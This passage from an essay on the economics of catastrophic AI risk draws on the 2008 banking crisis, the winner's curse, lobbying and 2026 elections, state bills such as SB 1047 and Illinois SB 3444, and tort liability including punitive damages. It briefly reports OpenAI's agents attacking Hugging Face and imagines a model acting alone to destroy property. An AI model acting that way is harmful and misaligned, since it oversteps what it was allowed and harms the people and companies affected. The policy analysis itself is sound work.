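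The chief executives also held on to their shares. More than three-quarters reported no sales in 2007 or 2008, and a search found no trades that would have protected them against a fall in the share price. They lost $31.5 million each on average, although the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that these executives took risks they wrongly thought would pay off for shareholders.

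Even if chief executives did not cheat their shareholders, as that conclusion implies, they may still have imposed costs on the public. Shareholders in a heavily indebted bank keep the gains from a risky bet but can lose no more than their stake, so they can profit from risks that are bad for lenders and taxpayers. A chief executive who serves them faithfully will take those risks. The banks whose chief executives' interests were most closely aligned with shareholders' did worst, which the externality argument would also predict. Fahlenbrach and Stulz themselves cite research on how deposit insurance can make extra risk profitable for a bank's owners.

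In banking, large shareholdings did not produce safer companies. This matters for AI because people often take founders' large shareholdings as a sign that they will be careful.

### What mortgage specialists did with their own money

Bankers' statements and share trades are poor evidence of what they believed, because both affect their careers. Buying a house is a more private decision. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) traced the homes of 400 managers who worked in securitisation, the business of packaging loans into securities and selling them to investors. The managers came from the attendance list of an industry conference in January 2006. For comparison, the study also traced the homes of 400 analysts who covered other kinds of company and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

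Managers bought more homes between 2004 and 2006. If they had expected house prices to crash, they should have sold homes in those years, or at least avoided buying more.

| Per 100 homeowners a year, average for 2004–2006 | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

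The difference in purchases was clearest in 2005, when the managers made 12.1 purchases per 100 and the analysts 7.0. The gap in that period was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Compared with keeping their original homes, the managers lost 2.7 percentage points more from trading between 2000 and 2010 than the analysts did.

Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse with their own homes than managers at firms that bought those securities. If the sellers had known they were unloading bad assets on their customers before a crash, they should have done better.

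Large bonuses might explain some of the purchases. The managers' average income at the time of purchase rose by 37 percent between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, more than the analysts' did. But managers who knew that the boom would soon end would have treated the extra income as temporary and bought homes that were cheaper relative to their income. Cheng and colleagues found no sign of this, although their income data are rough.

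The study has two important gaps. The managers could have bet against housing in ways that property records do not show. They also did not buy the kind of homes that borrowers with poor credit bought, so they might have known that particular loans were bad without expecting prices to fall everywhere.

### Knowing that a disaster is likely and knowing that it is possible

The evidence from home purchases and share sales counts strongly against the idea that bankers knew a crash was coming, but it is much less informative about whether they knew one might come. A banker who thought there was a 10 percent chance of a crash could still have bought a second home and kept their shares, because nine times out of ten both would have done well. If the crash then came, the banker would have lost a fortune even though they had understood the risk.

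Bebchuk and colleagues argue that bank executives had a reason to accept an excessive chance of ruin at some uncertain date, even if they did not expect ruin. The argument matters even more for AI, because the leaders of the main companies describe disaster as possible rather than likely. Personal losses after an AI disaster would not prove that a developer had been unaware of the risk.

### The winner's curse

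Mistaken beliefs can cause too much risk-taking even if developers are right on average. In an auction for an oil field, each company estimates how much oil is there, and the company with the highest estimate usually wins. That estimate is likely to be too high, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

Similarly, when several developers could each release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one can decide for everyone. Suppose that the true risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and that every developer sincerely wants to respect a limit of 5 percent. Their estimates centre on the true risk, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A single developer then has an 11 percent chance of estimating the risk below the limit and going ahead. With five developers making independent estimates, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 43 percent, and with ten it is 67 percent.

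Nobody in this example is selfish, and the result would not change if each developer valued strangers' lives as much as its own. Making developers share the public's fate doesn't help either, because the one that goes ahead thinks doing so is safe.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed such cases in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). One remedy they propose is that anyone tempted to act alone should ask why others who could have acted have not. If four well-informed rivals have held back a similar system, a fifth developer should doubt its own estimate. This is hard to do in a commercial race, where a rival may be silent only because its system isn't ready.

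The example exaggerates the problem if developers make the same mistakes. They read the same research and hire from one another, so their estimates are not independent. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance that any of them would go ahead would fall back to 11 percent, but if one did, all ten would.

Optimists may also be more likely to become developers. People who think that advanced AI is too dangerous to build tend not to found AI companies, and some people who reach that view while working at one leave, so the people who remain to make decisions are on average less worried. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' shares.

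But the leaders of AI companies do not sound like optimists. Amodei puts the risk far higher than the Metaculus forecasters do. If the winner's curse applies to these leaders, they must be optimistic about something narrower, such as how safe their own systems are or how soon they would notice a problem.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Each explanation makes different predictions about how developers will behave.

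| | If developers know the risk but don't bear it | If developers underestimate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private behaviour | More cautious than their public claims | Matches their public claims |
| Better evidence of danger | Changes little | Makes them more careful |
| Greater liability | Makes them more careful | Changes less, because they don't expect to pay |

The little evidence available suggests that some AI leaders say roughly the same things in private as in public. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in a private email, later released in a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. These messages fit the race in Tan's model, in which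 a developer goes ahead because it expects a rival to do so anyway. They don't suggest that Altman was unaware of the danger or secretly indifferent to it.

Private preparations are harder to interpret. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to. His preparations are weak evidence of a hidden belief, because he described them to a journalist and had several disasters in mind, including a man-made virus.

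No equivalent of the housing study exists for AI, and one would be difficult to design. A banker who foresaw the housing crash could save money by renting, but someone who foresees human extinction cannot profit from it, so their house purchases and share sales would reveal little about what they believe. Share sales could reflect fear of a smaller disaster that would ruin the company, but employees also sell shares to buy homes or diversify their savings.

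Bad incentives and mistaken beliefs both predict OpenAI's training halt in September 2026, because the incident behind it revealed a danger and also gave the company business reasons to stop. A cleaner test would look at how companies respond to alarming results that outsiders never hear about, though only the companies have those records. If they respond as strongly as they do to public results, the information itself is changing their decisions.

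No frontier developer has faced a damages claim for a catastrophe, so nobody can compare a developer's behaviour before and after such a claim. One informative experiment would be to ask developers to sign a binding promise to pay for any catastrophe their systems cause, up to everything they own. A company that considered the risk negligible would give up little by signing. A refusal would still be ambiguous, since the company might fear that a court would wrongly hold it responsible.

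There is therefore much less evidence on AI than on banking. Several AI leaders have described the danger publicly for years, which counts against the simplest version of the ignorance theory but does not settle whether they underestimate the risk from their own next release.

### Why the remedies differ and why both may be needed

Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $160 billion. A developer that can lose only $1 trillion, and believes the chance is 0.1 percent, will count just $1 billion of that harm. The table shows how much it would count if someone corrected one or both of these errors.

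| Harm the developer counts | Can lose $1 trillion | Would pay the full $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the risk is 0.1 percent | $1 billion | $16 billion |
| Knows the risk is 1 percent | $10 billion | $160 billion |

Because the errors multiply, full liability alone would still leave 90 percent of the harm out of the decision, and accurate information alone would leave out 94 percent.

If bad incentives are the main problem, the remedy is to make developers bear more of the loss. If the main problem is mistaken beliefs, decision-makers need better evidence from independent testing, reports of near misses, and reviews by people who gain nothing from a release. Requiring several separate groups to agree before a release would address the winner's curse in particular, because the most optimistic group could no longer decide alone. However, one overly pessimistic group could then block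 a useful system.

Bad incentives can also cause mistaken beliefs. A developer that would bear only a sixteenth of a loss has a sixteenth of the reason to pay for research into how likely that loss is. People also find it easier to believe what suits them. The economists Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper had Indian loan officers assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers whose pay gave them less reason to worry about defaults rated the same loans as less risky. Cheng and colleagues note that their own results are consistent with this. The securitisation managers may have been sincerely optimistic about housing because their jobs rewarded optimism.

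Mistaken beliefs can also make bad incentives worse. A lender who thinks house prices never fall nationwide will not insist on careful checks of borrowers, so the people who skip those checks have no reason to stop.

Some precautions work whether the problem is bad incentives or mistaken beliefs. One is capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses first. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks with more of it did better in the crisis. Secure containment during AI testing is similar, because it limits the damage even if the developer has misjudged the system. But someone still has to decide how much protection is enough, and before the crisis the regulators underestimated the risk too. Among the banks in the sample with available figures, the lowest capital ratio at the end of 2006 was 5.7 percent of risk-weighted assets, comfortably above the regulators' minimum of 4 percent.

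### Where the comparison with banking fails

A bank's lenders could expect a rescue because the government would still exist after the crash. Nobody can rescue a company or its creditors after human extinction, so the expectation of a rescue cannot encourage anyone to risk extinction. But it could encourage a developer to risk a smaller disaster, if the developer thought the government needed its technology too much to let the company fail.

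Debt also matters less for AI developers than it did for banks. Anthropic is much further from bankruptcy than Lehman was, so its incentive to take too much risk comes mainly from harm that would fall on outsiders.

AI companies also have nothing like deposit insurance. The US government guarantees bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, up from $100,000 before the crisis, so most depositors have no reason to ask what their bank does with their money. Investors in AI companies can lose their whole investment, so they have a reason to watch for dangers, at least those that threaten the company.

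Another difference is that a bank does most of its damage by failing, whereas an AI developer could cause a catastrophe while highly profitable, so keeping it solvent would not keep the public safe. Economists also have many banking crises to learn from, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia of the IMF counted 151 banking crises between 1970 and 2017. Knowing about the crises before 2008 did not prevent that year's crash, but it gave people a way to check the claim that one was implausible.

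### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI's financing

The closest that AI has come to the banks' guarantee is a suggestion that the government back loans for data centres. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government might help the company finance its computing by providing a backstop, a promise to cover losses above some level. She said this would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same equipment. By then OpenAI had made commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and it expected to end the year with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion.

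Friar corrected herself within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The word "backstop", she said, had muddied her point that industry and government both had a role in building American capacity. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States, but he considered that a separate matter.

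A guarantee of the kind Friar described would have worked much like the one banks had. If it cut the interest rate on $100 billion of loans from 9 to 5 percent, the borrower would save $4 billion a year and taxpayers would take over the risk of default. Lenders would have less reason to ask whether the data centres could pay for themselves. The guarantee would not have covered people injured by an AI system, so it would have left that externality in place and added another.

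Official denials do not always stop lenders from expecting a rescue. Before 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stated on their securities that the government did not guarantee them. Investors still lent to them at low interest rates, and in September 2008 the government took over both companies and protected their lenders. Sacks gave a reason to think AI would be different: the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and others would take the place of any that failed. This is a good argument for letting one company fail, but it is weaker if several have borrowed to build data centres on the same forecast of demand, because they could all fail together.

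## Why a few large winners can outweigh many people at small risk in politics

Making developers bear the cost of catastrophic risk usually requires a law, and developers can lobby against laws that would cost them money. The public has far more at stake in total, but hundreds of millions of people share that stake, so no one person has much reason to pay for a campaign.

### Why small groups organise more easily

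The economist Mancur Olson explained this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a law, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to help. A self-interested member will therefore contribute only if their own share of the benefit is worth more than what they put in.

Suppose a proposed law would cost a developer $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the earlier calculation, that cut is worth $34 trillion to Americans, or $100,000 each. If a $50 million campaign would make the law one percentage point less likely to pass, the campaign is worth $100 million to the developer, so the developer would pay for it. An equally effective campaign for the law would be worth $340 billion to the public, 3,400 times as much, but only $1,000 to each person. Someone who gave $1,000 would fund one fifty-thousandth of the campaign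 and gain about two cents' worth of safety.

People in this example have a lot to gain, but they benefit whether or not they contribute. Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can offer members something outsiders can't have, as American farm organisations did with insurance. AI safety campaigners have little like that to offer, so they depend on donors who care about other people or have their own reasons to want the law.

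For AI, Olson's theory predicts that a few developers and investors will organise well, that the public will hardly organise at all, and that legislators will reject or weaken costly rules even when most voters want them.

### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can pay subsidies, fix prices and keep out competitors, which companies can't easily do for themselves. For example, he noted that the board regulating American airlines had not let in a new major airline since 1938.

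Stigler's theory predicts that AI developers will ask for rules and get ones that suit them. They might want licences that start-ups cannot afford, or one mild national standard in place of fifty different state laws.

Olson's theory can explain why a safety law fails and Stigler's can explain why one passes, so together they fit almost any outcome. A fair test has to be based on what a law makes developers do and how much that costs them.

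### What companies spend on lobbying

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These filings add up to $5.79 million; the $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog group's figure, and Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million, more than the three companies' reported total, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Across all industries, clients paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

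Six large technology companies together had about one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to a count by Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Olson's theory predicts this imbalance.

But these sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue that quarter. If a few million dollars could reliably stop a law that would cost developers billions, we would expect them to spend far more. The economist Gordon Tullock noticed the same puzzle in other industries in 1972. Perhaps lobbying gets companies a hearing but rarely changes the result. Or perhaps companies need to spend only a little because few organised opponents spend anything, which would support Olson's argument.

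Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the companies' lobbying has been as much about winning government support as about deterring regulation. OpenAI's filing covered safety oversight, cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. That protection could let rivals warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models or agree to slow down together, but it could also make it easier for them to limit competition, as Stigler would expect.

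### The November 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws. It has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First supports candidates who want stricter regulation. The table gives the results that NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

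| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest victory came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future's network also spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost in November.

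The side that wanted stricter rules spent more, which seems to contradict Olson, but Scripps News reports that half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised came from Anthropic. The group therefore relies heavily on one developer that disagrees with its rivals to counter the industry's influence, and that funding could disappear if Anthropic changed its mind.

Both networks largely avoided the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Fewer people vote in primaries, so an advertisement can make more difference there.

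Public opinion was against the industry. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In the NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But HR NEWS reports that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Legislators can safely ignore a majority opinion if few people base their votes on it.

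Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) treat the Democrats' victory as a warning to politicians allied with the AI industry in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Democrats did well in many places for many reasons, so we can't tell from the results how much AI contributed. Opposition to data centres was easier to see, with 43 cities voting to restrict them. This fits Olson's theory, because a data centre's neighbours are a small group with a large and immediate stake in whether it gets built.

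The industry is also divided. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after an outcry from OpenAI employees over the Bores race. Employees can pressure an executive in ways that voters cannot, because the company would struggle to replace them.

A political committee that only wants to stop a law can succeed even if it loses elections. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible presidential veto, so opponents can stop it by winning at any one of these stages.

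### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, despite opposition, but the governor vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

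OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings. The veto fits Olson's theory, but lobbying may not have caused it. Newsom's argument has some basis, since smaller models can also be dangerous, and some academic researchers and Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill.

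A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. But it does not make a developer pay for a catastrophe. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

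### Attempts to override state laws

Blocking a law is easier than passing one, which works against the industry when it needs a new law. To free developers from state AI laws, Congress would have to pass a federal law that overrides them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had objected. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Later that year, an attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state's law by himself.

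The industry's supporters kept trying to limit state laws. In June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would accept some limits on state laws in exchange for protections for children and against deepfakes, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. In July, Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, still described the companies' attempts to persuade Congress as unsuccessful.

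AI companies lobbied and still lost the 99-to-1 vote, despite having far more money than their opponents. Much of the opposition came from state officials, a small group who stood to lose some of their own power, while the millions of people at risk remained unorganised.

### The Illinois bill to limit liability

In Illinois, the industry's supporters tried to reduce liability directly. In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that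 would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, a developer had to meet these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a report on the model's risks when it released the model.

The developer could skip both publications if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The bill required a protocol to cover subjects such as testing and cybersecurity, but it did not specify how safe a model had to be.

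A careless developer would have owed more for a smaller disaster. Suppose its model, acting alone, broke into a company's systems and destroyed $900 million of property because the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The owners could sue the developer for negligence. If the same carelessness destroyed $1.1 billion of property, the developer would owe nothing as long as it had met the conditions. Once the damage passed $1 billion, limiting further damage would not reduce what the developer owed.

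SB 3444 would have excused even companies that could pay for the harm, since $1 billion is less than half a percent of Anthropic's cash after its share sale. It would have lowered K, the developer's possible loss, and so raised the private threshold. It would also have blocked negligence claims, which Weil considered the only route clearly open to victims.

OpenAI testified for the bill. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), WIRED reported in April that several policy experts considered it more extreme than anything the company had supported before. The same coverage cited an advocacy group's poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Such answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, but even a much smaller majority would mean the bill was unpopular. Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the bill was unlikely to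 pass and that Anthropic supported a rival bill.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for approval. Her explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's central provision. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

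SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended the deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, listed no further action in July.

Instead, Illinois enacted SB 315, which grew out of the rival bill and was endorsed by both Anthropic and OpenAI. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds independent audits. SB 3444 failed despite support from one of the world's most valuable companies, perhaps because a proposal to excuse developers after 100 deaths is easy to understand. A technical change to the legal definition of reasonable care could have a similar effect on liability and attract much less attention.

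### Why developers ask for rules

Developers' support for regulation does not fit the simplest version of Olson's theory, but it could come from several motives. One is an advantage over smaller rivals, though this advantage is too small to explain much. An audit that costs $5 million a year, for example, would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's. The main duties in California's law also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups are exempt.

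A preference for weak rules explains more of OpenAI's behaviour. Its chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, calls its plan "reverse federalism", which means persuading large states to pass similar laws until those laws become a national standard. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) describes the aim as state safety laws "that the industry can live with". The strategy has worked quite well. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the common template as effectively a national standard.

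This is close to what Stigler predicted. Developers published safety frameworks before the states required them, so much of the new law makes existing practice mandatory. The law's audits go beyond existing practice, and OpenAI accepted them after the industry had gotten audits removed from New York's bill. But a company could comply with every requirement and still leave victims with most of the cost of a catastrophe.

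Some developers may want stricter rules because they are worried. A developer caught in a race like Tan's would gain from a law that bound everyone, so it could sincerely support one even if it cared only about itself. A voluntary pledge such as the White House accord of September 2026 is a poor substitute, since any company that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to cheat too.

The incidents of 2026 gave developers another reason to want rules. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A company that expects regulation anyway may do better by helping to write it. If this is a company's main motive, its support for rules should weaken when public attention fades.

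Companies' positions on liability reveal more about their motives than their support for disclosure does, because liability could cost them far more. According to the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, the policy analyst Dean Ball, whom OpenAI hired in June 2026, called a federal standard that shielded developers from most liability the easiest goal for the industry to agree on. Anthropic, however, was willing to accept some liability under California's SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked the state to drop much of the enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred and to concentrate on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. After amendments, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

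## Making developers pay damages

If a developer had to compensate everyone its systems harmed, that harm would become one of its own costs. This idea has support well beyond safety campaigners. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. But damages change a developer's decisions only if victims can win in court and the developer can pay. Many victims of an AI system would struggle to win under current American law, and no developer could pay for the largest disasters.

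### What a victim has to prove

Someone who sues a developer for negligence in the United States has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the developer owed the victim reasonable care.
- **Breach:** the developer failed to take that care.
- **Causation:** the failure led to the harm, and directly enough for a court to hold the developer responsible.
- **Damage:** the victim suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

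Breach would often be the hardest element to prove. Under a test Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. The victim has to identify such a precaution. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil says this will be difficult while nobody knows how to build reliably safe systems. A victim would have a better chance if the developer had skipped a precaution that its rivals routinely take.

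Courts also look at only a narrow range of a defendant's choices. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way. A court might ask whether a developer tested its system properly, but probably not whether it should have built such a powerful system at all.

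Duty and causation are harder to prove when several parties are involved. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it to a user who commits a crime with it. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. In many states, victims can collect the whole award from any company that a court holds liable, while in others they can collect from each company only its share. If a frontier developer were 20 percent responsible for $1 billion of harm and a bankrupt start-up were responsible for the rest, the victims could collect $1 billion from the developer under the first rule but only $200 million under the second.

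A developer can contribute to harm too indirectly to be held liable. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the stronger competition by taking less care. If OpenAI's next system hurts someone, no court will hold Meta liable, although its decision to publish the model made the competition more dangerous.

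Damage is usually easy to show after an injury, but courts don't compensate for every loss. Weil gives election interference as an example of a harm that courts cannot compensate. Courts also tend to award less for a death than the value of a statistical life that regulators use, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it.

Victims can also sue over a defective product under what lawyers call strict liability. For a badly designed product, though, courts generally ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is nearly the same question as in a negligence case. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a lawsuit against xAI by a woman who says its chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She claims defective design and failure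 to warn as well as negligence. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) mentions defamation and wrongful-death suits against AI companies, one of which ended in a settlement, which may compensate a family but gives later courts no ruling to follow.

### What strict liability would change

If you keep a tiger and it bites off a neighbour's hand, you have to pay damages no matter how careful you were. Weil wants the same rule for frontier AI. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care, such as blasting with dynamite.

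Suppose each AI agent that a developer sells does $3,000 of harm to bystanders on average. Monitoring an agent costs $500 and reduces the average harm to $1,000.

| | Negligence, if courts require monitoring | Negligence, if they don't | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer monitor the agent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average harm per sale | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Developer's average cost per sale | $500 | $0 | $1,500 |

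Strict liability makes the developer monitor its agent even if courts don't know that monitoring is possible. It also affects how many agents the developer sells. Suppose a sale would earn $800 before the costs of monitoring and harm, and the customer gains nothing beyond what it pays for. Under negligence with monitoring, the developer makes the sale and keeps $300, although society as a whole is $700 worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $700, so it doesn't sell. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows more generally that both rules can lead to the right amount of care, but only strict liability also makes people do less of a risky activity.

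Strict liability gives developers a reason to consider possible harm when they decide whether and when to deploy a system, and much of the risk from AI comes from those decisions. It also rewards them for discovering new precautions, while negligence requires only established ones. It would also spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means for a technology they barely understand.

However, strict liability can stop useful sales. If the customer in the example gained another $1,000 beyond the price, the sale would have a net benefit to society of $300, but the developer would still refuse it. Weil would reward such benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes.

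Courts could apply strict liability to frontier AI without a new law, but Weil doubts they will, because courts have never treated software as abnormally dangerous. Developers could also argue that AI is no longer uncommon, since hundreds of millions of people use it. Victims could reply that very few companies train frontier models.

### Liability in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who need to prove fault still depend on the separate laws of the EU's 27 member countries.

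The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. A developer can also be liable if its defective model makes another company's product unsafe.

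The directive has gaps that matter for catastrophic harm. It compensates people but not companies, and mainly for death, injury, lost data and damage to private property. If a cyberattack shut down banks and factories, the directive would not cover most of the losses. A company can also escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. AI developers might use this defence often, because their systems do things that nobody predicted.

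The old directive let countries cap a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products, at €70 million or more. The new one drops that option.

### Charging for disasters that have not happened

Even perfect strict liability would fail for the worst disasters, because damages come after the harm, when the developer may be bankrupt or nobody may be left to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for these risks earlier through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for both the accident and the larger risk it had taken.

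Suppose that deploying a system in a certain way has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident the developer can pay for, and a 0.001 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. Only one deployment in 100 leads to an accident and a lawsuit, so courts would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages per accident to make the developer pay that full expected loss on average.

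This would change how much the developer spends on safety. If a $30 million measure halved the chance of the catastrophe, it would halve the punitive damages, saving the developer $50 million on average. Without punitive damages, a developer with $1 trillion to lose would save only $5 million from the measure and would not pay for it.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for S, the punitive damages that one victim receives:

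S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, $100 million in the example.
- CP is the compensation the victim receives for the actual injury.
- CT is the total harm that the developer could have expected to cause and compensate.
- EP measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
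- EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries the system might cause.

If the accident would cost one victim $50 million, CP is $50 million and CT is 1 percent of that, or $500,000. With only one kind of accident, EP equals EA. The formula gives $100 million × 100 × 1, which is $10 billion.

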